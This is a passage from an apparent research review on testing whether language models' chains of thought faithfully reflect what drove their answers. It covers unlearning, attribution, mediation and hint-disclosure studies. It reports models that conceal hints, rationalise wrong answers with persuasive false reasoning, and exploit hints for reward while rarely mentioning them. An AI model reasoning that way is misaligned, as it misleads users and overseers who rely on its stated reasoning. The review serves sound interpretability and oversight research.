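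To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The entropy and gradient measures also scored Qwen as more faithful. The necessity measure, which blocks the chain, ranked the two models in the wrong order because removing the chain changed Qwen's answers less.

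Jia and colleagues conclude that this version of necessity is biased. But one would also expect this result if Qwen could take the answer straight from the hint and then wrote an honest chain that it didn't need. Acknowledging a hint and needing the chain are different properties, so a good measure of one may rank two models differently from a good measure of the other. Comparing only two models is also a weak test, since a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

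The KL version of completeness also has a problem when a model is almost certain of its answer. In a model trained to repair computer code, the score varied erratically with the model's remaining uncertainty, while the gradient version varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, but they describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of what the model computes.

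### Unlearning a step

The methods so far are contextual tests, which change the text the model reads or can use. Tutek and colleagues propose a parametric test, which changes the model's parameters. If a chain states that metals conduct electricity, they try to remove that fact from the parameters and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

1. The model answers the question once directly and once after writing a chain. The test goes ahead only if the two answers agree.
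2. The tester divides the chain into sentences and trains a separate copy of the model to unlearn each one. The training targets only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the copy forgets the information and not how to write a chain.
3. Each copy answers the question directly, without a chain.

The hard score is 1 if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer and 0 otherwise. The soft score for a sentence is how much unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer. If unlearning the fact about metals lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.35, that sentence's soft score is 0.45.

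A changed answer would mean little if unlearning had damaged the model generally, so Tutek and colleagues included several controls. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science, sport and general knowledge. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19 to 72 percent on average, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions, 95 to 99.5 percent of answers stayed the same, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

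Unlearning changed the answer for 22 to 71 percent of the chains. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it identified more chains as faithful than adding a mistake did. For Llama 3 8B on difficult science questions, unlearning identified 39.6 percent as faithful, compared with 16.2 percent for adding a mistake. For Phi-3 on general-knowledge questions, unlearning identified fewer, at 22.2 percent compared with 49.7 percent. A test that identifies more chains as faithful isn't necessarily more accurate, and deciding between the two would require chains whose faithfulness is already known.

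The hard score also gives longer chains more chances to pass. If each round of unlearning changes 2 percent of unrelated answers, a five-sentence chain has about a 10 percent chance of passing by accident (1 − 0.98⁵). If each round changes 5 percent, the chance is about 23 percent. The highest reported rates are far above these levels, but some of the lower ones should probably be discounted a little.

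Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly a sentence was unlearned and how often the answer changed, which they take as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But more thorough unlearning also damages the model more, which could explain some of the correlation. The chains written after unlearning are better evidence of faithfulness. When the answer changed both with and without a chain, a judge model classified the new chain as arguing for a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of cases.

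Unlearning works better than the text tests when the model doesn't need its chain. A model may answer a science question correctly without writing anything, but if its chain accurately states the fact it used, making the model forget that fact should change the answer. However, the test can't cover questions on which writing a chain changes the answer, and those are the ones where the model needs its chain most. Tutek and colleagues also chose questions about facts because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the apple problem would be a poor candidate even for a model that could solve it without a chain.

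The answer may stay unchanged because the unlearning failed, because the model had another way to reach the answer, or because the chain was unfaithful. The hard score is therefore best read as a lower bound on how many chains are faithful.

People's judgments of how relevant each sentence was only weakly matched its effect on the models' answers. Tutek and colleagues asked human raters how strongly each sentence supported the answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft scores.

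### Removing shared concepts

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal vectors but not the text or the parameters. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal vector down into a small number of learned features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.

They run the model once without a chain and once with one, and record which features are active just as it answers. Suppose features 2, 5, 9 and 14 are active when the model answers directly, and features 5, 9 and 20 are active after the chain. Features 5 and 9 are shared. The tester subtracts them from the internal vector in the direct run and measures how far the probability of the answer falls:

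Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, Δp is 0.50. Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δp as evidence that the chain involves the same concepts that support the direct answer. Like Tutek and colleagues, they use only questions on which the two answers agree.

The controls show that the shared features matter much more than others. In the direct run, removing an equal number of randomly chosen features active in only one of the two runs had almost no effect. Leaving the features that represent the answer letters A to D out of the shared set hardly changed the results, so the effect isn't just due to the model preparing to write a particular letter.

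The amount of overlap predicted the effect poorly. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. So two runs can share many concepts that contribute little to the answer.

The results varied widely between tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the average Δp across the model's layers was 0.92 on ARC Easy, 0.64 on LogiQA and 0.17 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. ARC Easy is the task on which Lanham and colleagues' model depended least on its chains. The contrast makes sense because Δp measures how much the direct answer relies on concepts that are also active after the chain, and this can be high even if the model doesn't need to write anything. (Δp also can't exceed the original probability of the answer, so uncertain direct answers may be part of the reason for the low score on GSM8K.)

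Larger models in the same family generally scored higher, the opposite of the trend with size that Lanham and colleagues found. On LogiQA, for example, the average score was 0.51 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.64 for Qwen3-8B. The two results are compatible because a larger model may depend less on the written text while its direct answer and its chain of thought draw more on the same concepts.

Δp also varies by layer. For Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA, it averaged 0.15 across layers but peaked at 0.35. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the peak or the average, but the two give quite different impressions of this model.

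It is debatable whether Δp measures the faithfulness of the text, because the test never changes what the chain says. A false justification that discusses the right subject and ends in the same answer could activate many of the same concepts as a true one. Wang and colleagues also found that concepts with a strong effect on the answer didn't always appear in the written chain. They describe their measure more narrowly, as capturing causally important features that the two runs share, and that description fits the evidence better than "faithfulness".

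### Dependence that the chain does not justify

A chain of thought also implies how its steps are related. For example, "3 apples were left and 6 more arrived, so there were 9" implies that the 9 follows from the 3 and the 6. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) test whether the model relies on its earlier steps in the way the chain suggests.

They first have a language model go through the chain and list, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it. They then calculate the tested model's probabilities for every token of that step in three conditions: with all the earlier steps, with only the supporting ones, and with none. D₁ is the KL divergence between the first two conditions, and D₂ is the divergence between the last two. Added up over all the steps and the final answer, they give

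unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Inefficiency is the share of the same total that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer. If D₁ is 2 and D₂ is 8 over a whole chain, and 3 of the 10 units belong to a detour the model later abandoned, unfaithfulness is 0.2 and inefficiency is 0.3. A chain can be inefficient without being unfaithful, for example if the model followed the detour as written.

Liu and colleagues tested the measure by giving Qwen3-30B extra information and telling it not to mention that information in its chain of thought. When they told the model that an expert endorsed its original answer, unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9 to 6.2 percent on another, while the score for the whole chain didn't rise. When they gave it an outline of the solution, the score for the whole chain rose instead, from 17.7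 to 18.9 percent on the first set and from 26.0 to 32.8 percent on questions that combine several facts. The measure therefore gives some indication of where in the chain the hidden information had its effect, though some of the changes are small.

Inefficiency responded more strongly to the prompt. On the first set of mathematics problems, it fell from 35.6 to 17.7 percent when the prompt asked the model to avoid redundant reasoning, and rose to 48.5 percent when the prompt asked it to elaborate on its detours. Removing the inefficient steps and regenerating the answers changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

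Neither score reliably indicated whether an answer was correct. But unfaithfulness at the final answer correlated with uncertainty (rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80), so it may identify answers the model was less sure of.

The definition of a supporting step can count harmless behaviour as unfaithful. "Lunch used 20, which left 3" follows from the apple question alone, so it needs no support from the sentence before it. If the model takes the number 23 from that sentence instead of the question, all of this dependence counts toward D₁. The measure also requires the model to continue from chains with missing steps, which are odd inputs, just as truncated chains are.

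The results also depend on the list of supporting steps. Liu and colleagues had three language models produce these lists for the same chains, and the lists matched closely, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. However, the models could all have made the same mistakes about what justifies a step.

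## Influence that reaches the answer through the reasoning

A demonstration may influence an answer only through the chain of thought, and an attribution method applied only to the final step misses this influence.

### Demonstrations hidden behind a chain

Ye and colleagues repeated their adding-versus-multiplying test on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, this time with chain-of-thought reasoning. In their printed prompt, nine of the ten demonstrations are like "saw, 2 → saw, 4", which fits both adding two and doubling. The aha example, "which, 1 → which, 3", rules out doubling. The question is "I, 3", so the right answer is "I, 5", whereas doubling would give "I, 6". The model reasoned step by step, and Ye and colleagues then applied the attribution methods only to the step where it wrote the answer.

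| Method | Share of credit on the chain | Top-1 accuracy | Top-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input erasure | 82.1% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Gradient norm | 35.4% | 12.4% | 37.6% |
| Input × gradient | 23.0% | 14.9% | 29.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 8.9% | 22.7% |
| Random scores | – | 10% | 20% |

Every method did worse with chains of thought than without them. Erasure, generally the best method in the earlier experiments, found the aha example about as often as guessing would.

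Suppose the chain ends with "The rule adds 2, and 3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is". The model only has to copy the 5. If the tester hides the aha example at this point, the probability of 5 hardly changes, because the chain still contains the rule and the result. The aha example gets a score near zero, and its rank among the ten demonstrations is close to random. But if the example had been missing from the start, the model might have written that the rule doubles the number, and answered 6. The methods miss this effect because it occurred many tokens earlier, at steps they did not score.

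Erasure's low score is therefore correct about the final step but misleading about why the model answered 5. To measure the demonstration's whole influence, a tester can remove it and have the model write a new chain. This requires a full generation for every demonstration, and if the model samples its words at random, some of the differences between chains will be due to chance.

The methods also gave different estimates of how much the answer relied on the chain. Even for a single method, the estimate depended on how Ye and colleagues combined the token scores. With integrated gradients, the chain's share of the credit was 42.9 percent when they added the scores, but 7.5 percent when they used only the highest score in each piece of text.

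### Passing credit back through the chain

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), proposed a method called CAGE that keeps track of influence between generated sentences. Ordinary attribution scores each sentence of the output against the prompt and discards its scores on earlier parts of the output. CAGE keeps those scores and uses them to pass credit back:

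1. Apply any attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring all the text before it, including text the model generated.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
3. Whenever a generated sentence receives credit, divide that credit among the pieces of text it relied on, until all of it has reached the prompt.

Suppose three pieces of text come before the answer: the aha example, one other demonstration and a one-sentence chain of thought. Each number shows how much the text in its row depended on the text in its column.

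| | Aha example | Other demonstration | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Ordinary attribution reads the prompt scores from the bottom row and ranks the other demonstration above the aha example. CAGE also passes back the chain's 0.80:

aha example = 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.61

other demonstration = 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.39

The ranking is now reversed. For longer chains, the calculation has to cover every route through the generated text. If A is the full table of scores, the total influence is

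A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers routes with one intermediate sentence, A³ covers routes with two, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can only influence later ones.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with ordinary attribution on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods as starting points. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. With four relevant sentences, an equal share is 25 percent, and anything from 12.5 to 37.5 percent counts as roughly equal. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average, but its highest average score was 0.635, so many relevant sentences still received too much or too little credit.

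They also ran deletion tests. These replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE won all 120 comparisons on word problems, questions that combine several facts, and lists of facts, though some differences were tiny (0.184 against 0.185 in one case). The objection to deleting words also applies here, because a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is very unusual text.

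None of these tasks used demonstrations to define a rule, so the results don't show whether CAGE would find the aha example. It could have trouble there because it removes negative scores, which hides any demonstration that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz remove them because negative scores can flip sign repeatedly as they pass through the graph. The method also scales scores, which can otherwise grow out of control. In their checks on a subset of settings, the full procedure usually gave the best results, though for one attribution method, dropping the scaling slightly improved a deletion score, from 0.351 to 0.346 (lower is better).

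Because CAGE scales the scores to 1, it also assigns all the credit to the prompt. If a model would have added two by default, CAGE cannot give that default any credit.

The method also treats each sentence as a uniform mixture of its sources. Suppose a sentence in the chain reads "The word is 'I' and the rule adds 2". The answer may depend only on the rule, which came from the aha example, but CAGE also credits the question for supplying the word. Scoring single tokens would reduce this problem but require a much larger table.

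Later work supports the idea of tracing influence in steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to long conversations with AI agents, in which a reply may depend on an earlier reply that used a fact from much further back. On one benchmark, ordinary attribution found an average of 18 percent of the true sources with two of its scoring methods, and tracing through the intermediate replies raised this to 87 percent. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also adds up direct and indirect routes of influence, in models that reason about images.

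### Direct and indirect effects

CAGE estimates indirect influence by multiplying scores, whereas causal mediation analysis measures it by experiment. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the method with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The natural direct effect of the drug is the change in recovery when patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

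For a language model, the drug could be a hint in the prompt and the aspirin the chain of thought. Let x be the question and c the chain the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the chain the model then writes. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

natural direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

natural indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

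total effect = p(x_h, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.35, and using the new chain without the hint raises it to 0.55. The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

These add up to 0.70, but the total effect may be larger or smaller because the hint and the chain can interact. If the new chain already strongly supports the hinted answer, the hint may add little, and the probability with both might be only 0.60. The total effect would then be 0.50. The total effect can instead exceed the sum if the chain makes the hinted answer more likely only when the model can also see the hint. In Pearl's most extreme example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment works, but its natural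 direct effect is zero, and so is its indirect effect if aspirin does nothing by itself.

The parts do add up to the total if the tester measures the indirect effect with the hint present, which is how *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) defines it. In the example, the indirect effect is then 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 instead of 0.45, and adding the direct effect of 0.25 gives the total of 0.50. The chain accounts for 90 percent of the total effect by one definition and 50 percent by the other, so anyone reporting how much of an influence passes through the chain needs to state which definition they used.

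A tester can run the same language model with and without a hint, and can place either chain after either prompt. This avoids one difficulty that Pearl describes, which is that doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug and so need extra assumptions to estimate natural effects. Mixing chains and prompts may produce an odd input, for example if the chain refers to a hint missing from the prompt.

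Erasing a demonstration while keeping the original chain measures only the demonstration's direct effect. We would expect Ye and colleagues' result if most of the aha example's influence was indirect.

### Hints that work through the chain

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to study hints that changed a model's answer but that the chain did not mention. They tested five models on multiple-choice questions with three kinds of hint:

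- **Professor:** the prompt claims that a Stanford professor thinks a particular answer is right.
- **Metadata:** the prompt gives the answer in a block of XML, a format for structured data.
- **Black squares:** the prompt marks the correct option with black squares in four demonstrations, and marks the hinted option in the same way in the question.

The black squares are the closest test of in-context learning, because the model has to infer from the demonstrations that the squares indicate the answer.

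With the professor's hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, but the direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma 3 4B on two sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The direct effect generally dominated with metadata, and the indirect effect dominated with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away and so encourages the model to justify it afterwards, whereas a subtler hint shapes the reasoning that leads to the answer.

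In one of their examples, the model had to say what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". When metadata pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. The chain doesn't mention the metadata, but it contains a bad argument that could lead a model to "open" even without the hint. A chain can also carry a hint's influence by leaving options out. In another example, the model considered glaciers and grasslands before the hint but skipped both afterwards.

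Results for the larger models were mixed. Llama 3.3 70B showed indirect effects with all three hints. But for Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason at length, the indirect effect of metadata was negative on both sets of questions. For instance, the probability of the hinted answer might fall from 0.10 at baseline to 0.05 when the model was given the chain written with the metadata present, but not the metadata itself. The model had switched to the hinted answer in these cases, so the switch must have come from the metadata directly or from its combination with the chain. Perhaps the chain supported another option and the model chose the hinted answer anyway. Zaman and Srivastava suggest more cautiously that chains in reasoning models may suppress implicit hints.

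The evidence about black squares is thinner than the rest because the squares rarely changed an answer. They changed 6 to 95 answers per combination of model and dataset, out of 229 to 2,376 questions. The analysis also excludes Llama 3 8B on two datasets because most of its reasoning chains were empty or degenerate.

A large indirect effect could also come from copying, because the example chains end by stating the answer, as in "the electrical path must be open". A model that copied this last sentence would show the effect even if it ignored every earlier step. Removing the last sentence from the chain would help separate copying from reasoning, though an earlier step may already make the answer obvious.

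The experiment is good evidence that these chains have some effect on the answer and are not merely written after the fact. It doesn't show that they are honest, since an answer can depend on a misleading chain. There is a separate dispute over whether a chain that leaves out a hint is unfaithful or only incomplete.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures mediation inside the model, one layer at a time. It compares the drop caused by intervening on the model's internal states at the chain's tokens with the drop from a control intervention:

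mediation index = max(0, drop for chain − drop for control) / (drop for chain + drop for control)

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The paper calls 1 minus the index, also 0.5 here, "bypass". To avoid dividing noise by noise, it sets the index to 0 when both drops are tiny, which makes the bypass 1. A high bypass can therefore mean that neither intervention had much effect, which is not evidence that the question influenced the answer directly.

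### Comparing the sources of an answer and its explanation

An explanation might also be suspect if it draws on different parts of the prompt from the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, built a metric called CC-SHAP on this idea. It works for explanations written before or after the answer:

1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value φ for the answer by masking different parts of the input.
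2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that it becomes a share between −1 and 1.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares.

The score is 1 if the answer and the explanation draw on the input in the same proportions. Suppose a prompt consists of a hint, a question and a list of options. Their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the answer, but 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the explanation. The similarity is

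(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (√0.54 × √0.54) = 0.23 / 0.54 ≈ 0.43

The score is low because the hint mattered a lot for the answer and little for the explanation. A tester can see this from the shares without planting a hint or checking whether the explanation mentions it. The score can be negative if the tokens that make the answer more likely make the explanation less likely.

Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar contributions a necessary condition for faithfulness. This is debatable, because an answer and an explanation are different kinds of text. An answer of "B" depends on which option has that letter, but a good explanation may not need to mention it. An explanation also needs words from the question to form readable sentences, whether or not those words affected the answer.

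Chains of thought add the difficulty that Ye and colleagues encountered. CC-SHAP compares contributions only over the original input tokens. If an answer depends 80 percent on its chain and 20 percent on the question, CC-SHAP compares only the 20 percent, rescaled as if it were the whole. The chain might have passed on everything important from the question, but the score would not reflect that. Combining CC-SHAP with a method such as CAGE could address this but would take considerable extra computation, and CC-SHAP alone takes about four minutes per example.

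Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Average CC-SHAP scores were low, between −0.21 and 0.35 on the three tasks in their main results. The highest average was GPT-2's, the weakest model, on a task where its accuracy was no better than chance. Models tuned for chat generally scored higher than their base versions. CC-SHAP is still used, for example in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which studies how storing a model's parameters at lower precision affects its explanations.

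### Self-consistency and faithfulness

The existing tests disagreed widely. When Llama 2 7B had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, individual tests classified between 1 and 65 percent of its explanations as faithful. GPT-2 often scored 0 or 100 percent because the edits made no difference to its answers.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they change some text and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. A faithful explanation should be self-consistent, but self-consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, since a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to match. They apply this criticism to CC-SHAP too, although they think it comes closer to the model's internal workings. There is also no independent record of a model's reasoning that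 could settle disagreements between tests.

The disagreement between tests weakly supports this conclusion, because tests of different necessary conditions should give different results, just as a car can pass a brake test and fail an emissions test. The stronger part of the argument is that matching outputs can have different internal causes.

One reply is that changing the input reveals something about the process behind the answer. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 70B whether a description of a horse-drawn carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" shifted 0.7 of the probability between the possible labels, and the new explanation was that joyous horses are not scrawny. The word clearly influenced the answer, which is a fact about how the model decided, even though no one examined its parameters.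 Siegel and colleagues call an explanation's agreement with such facts explanatory faithfulness. They distinguish it from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the generated reasoning.

This reply works for claims about which inputs mattered, but less well for claims about how they mattered. According to the explanation, "joyous" counts against "scrawny", but the experiment would have had the same result if the model had simply reacted to an unusual adjective.

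A more modest defence is that failing a test can be informative even if passing is not. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) argues that an inconsistent explanation means the model must have reached its answer in some other way, though it accepts that a consistent explanation may still be unfaithful. But a faithful explanation may also fail the test. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that an inserted word may shift the model's attention to another part of the input, and the explanation may then be right not to mention the word.

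*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats tests of chains of thought as measures of self-consistency and proposes training models to do better on them. This training could make explanations more useful for predicting behaviour. It would also make it more important to distinguish consistency from faithfulness, since a model could learn to give matching outputs without its explanations describing how it produced them.

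Some tests do look inside the model, including the unlearning and concept-removal methods from the previous section. In their concept-removal experiments, Wang and colleagues found that when the model answered after a chain, removing the concepts shared by the direct answer and the chain had, on average, 0.88 times the effect of removing all the direct answer's concepts. This is an internal counterpart to CC-SHAP's comparison, and it makes completely separate processes for answering and explaining less likely for those answers. But as Parcalabescu and Frank note, even with access to a model's internals, it is unclear how far the two processes may differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

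## Whether the reasoning reports what influenced the answer

The mediation experiments showed that a hint can change an answer through a chain of thought that argues for the answer without mentioning the hint. A chain discloses an influence if it names, as a reason for the answer, something in the prompt that changed the answer. To measure disclosure, researchers usually plant the influence themselves, so they know what the chain should name.

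### The hint test

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain for the hinted question credits the hint.

disclosure rate = switched answers whose chain credits the hint / all switched answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and credits the hint in its chain of thought on 10 of those 40. Its disclosure rate is 25 percent, because the rate counts only the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer.

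A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. Suppose a model chooses among four options with some randomness and changes 9 percent of its answers between any two runs. If the changes spread evenly over the other three options, 3 percent of the answers will switch to the hinted option even if the hint has no effect, and a chain of thought that omits the hint will be accurate in those cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, and only hints that point to a wrong answer.

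The rate can rise without any chain mentioning more than before. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper removing information from a model's prompt achieves a perfect score of 1 if the model is deterministic and a second model correctly identifies whether an explanation credits the hint. For example, a wrapper could delete every uncredited hint and ask the question again. The model would return to its original answer in those cases, so the calculation would exclude them and only the disclosed cases would remain. This may be a good way to protect users from hidden influences, but the perfect score doesn't measure how often the model would have disclosed them without the wrapper.

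### Demonstrations that all have the answer A

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made the test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their prompts directly tests whether a chain includes what the model learned in context. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes the prompt as containing multiple-choice demonstrations whose answer is always "(A)". Models wrote chains arguing for "(A)" on a new question. Nothing in the prompt recommends "(A)", so a model can pick up the preference only from the pattern across the demonstrations. To disclose it, the chain would have to include something like "the answer has been A every time so far".

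*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose the biased option, and their chains of thought never referred to the pattern. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent.

Chua and colleagues, who include all four of the original authors, extended the test to nine biases. Two use misleading patterns in the demonstrations. One uses black squares, as in the mediation experiments, and GPT-3.5 chose the marked wrong option 52 percentage points more often with the squares than without them. In the other, the model judges whether a bet was worthwhile from its expected value, after demonstrations in which the good bets all happened to win. Those demonstrations raised the share of biased answers by 34 points.

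The team read 1,040 answers that went along with a bias. They found mentions of only two biases, a user's suggested answer and a ready-made argument for a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 mentioned each of these 4 percent of the time. None of the chains mentioned a pattern in the demonstrations. Chua and colleagues think learning such a pattern may involve a different mechanism from deferring to a user. Results from suggested answers may therefore not apply to in-context learning.

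The chains could also be persuasive. On a question about the effects of an oil spill, GPT-3.5 generated the explanation that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt was biased towards option B, it generated the explanation that oil can break down and increase those nutrients.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, repeated the test on newer models with three kinds of cue in the demonstrations: cultural references and framing, explicit marks on the correct answers, and correct answers that always come first. Models trained to reason reported the first two kinds somewhat more often than other models did, but both groups rarely reported that the correct answer always came first.

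Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning reports using a cue when relying on that cue seems reasonable. Their image experiments fit this idea. When models classified birds as land or water birds, every model's reasoning reported, at significant rates, using the background. When they judged whether a person was blond, no model's reasoning reported using the person's gender, although many models' reasoning did mention it.

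Another of their results makes biased demonstrations harder to interpret. For questions about images, they measured the effect of a cue as the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer minus its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. They compared prompts with biased demonstrations, unbiased demonstrations and no demonstrations. Biased demonstrations widened this accuracy gap for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, but not significantly for the other models, which often followed the cue anyway.

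A test of whether a model's chain of thought discloses the influence of in-context demonstrations needs unbiased demonstrations as a comparison. Suppose a model is 20 percentage points more accurate when the right answer is listed first, whichever demonstrations it is given. Its chain of thought should then report a general preference for the first option, and attributing that preference to the demonstrations would be wrong.

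Some chains revealed the bias without mentioning it. One described a refrigerator as more distant than a door and then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such chains inconsistent and found more of them when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The hint test gives an inconsistent chain the same score as a coherent justification, even though the contradiction gives the reader some warning.

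### Hints given to reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. According to the summary of its results in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Disclosure rose modestly and then levelled off under reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chains of thought mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

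Disclosure also seems to depend on whether a hint helps or harms. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A single disclosure rate for a model therefore depends heavily on which hints the tester chooses.

### From an omission to a verdict

The argument from these results to unfaithfulness has three premises:

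1. The hint changed the answer.
2. The chain doesn't mention the hint.
3. A faithful chain mentions whatever changed the answer.

If all three premises are true, the chain is unfaithful. Testing the first requires checking whether the answer switched by chance, and testing the second requires a reliable way to recognise a mention of the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava challenge the third. They argue that a language model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any account of it in sentences must leave things out. A chain that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate about the rest.

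Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's written reasoning omitted the influence of a hint and gave a false account of how the model reached its answer. The model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. Analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find that intermediate value.

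Another model might be undecided between two answers and then read that a professor favours the second. This leads it to reconsider the argument for that answer, and the argument decides its choice. The chain gives the argument but omits what prompted the model to reconsider it. Everything in the chain is true, including the reason that decided the answer, but the hint test scores both chains as failures.

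Zaman and Srivastava were answering Barez and colleagues, who argued in July 2025 that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In the 2026 version of that paper, an explanation is faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine. The chain need not cover every computation, but a hint that decided between two answers is clearly an important factor. Under this definition, the third premise holds for such hints, and the chain about the professor is unfaithful because it is incomplete.

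So part of the dispute is about the word "faithful". The rest is about how misleading the typical omission is, and here the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also distinguish a chain that is "lossy, not false" from one that misleads. They put unmentioned shortcuts in the first category and rationalised hints in the second. Their example of a shortcut is a model that added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what such numbers make. (It is an odd example of a chain that isn't false, because when asked for its method, the model said it had added digit by digit and carried the one.)

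The hint test checks only whether a chain mentions the hint, so it can't determine which category the chain belongs in. It does identify chains from which a reader couldn't learn whether the model was following the professor, but it doesn't show that the model invented the steps it wrote.

Barez and colleagues accept Zaman and Srivastava's caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. This is a reason not to rely on chains alone in fields such as medicine, but it leaves open how common unfaithfulness is. There is some evidence of such reliance. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning. By its classification, 21.7 percent had methods or safety arguments that depended on treating chains as an account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

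### Drawing more chains

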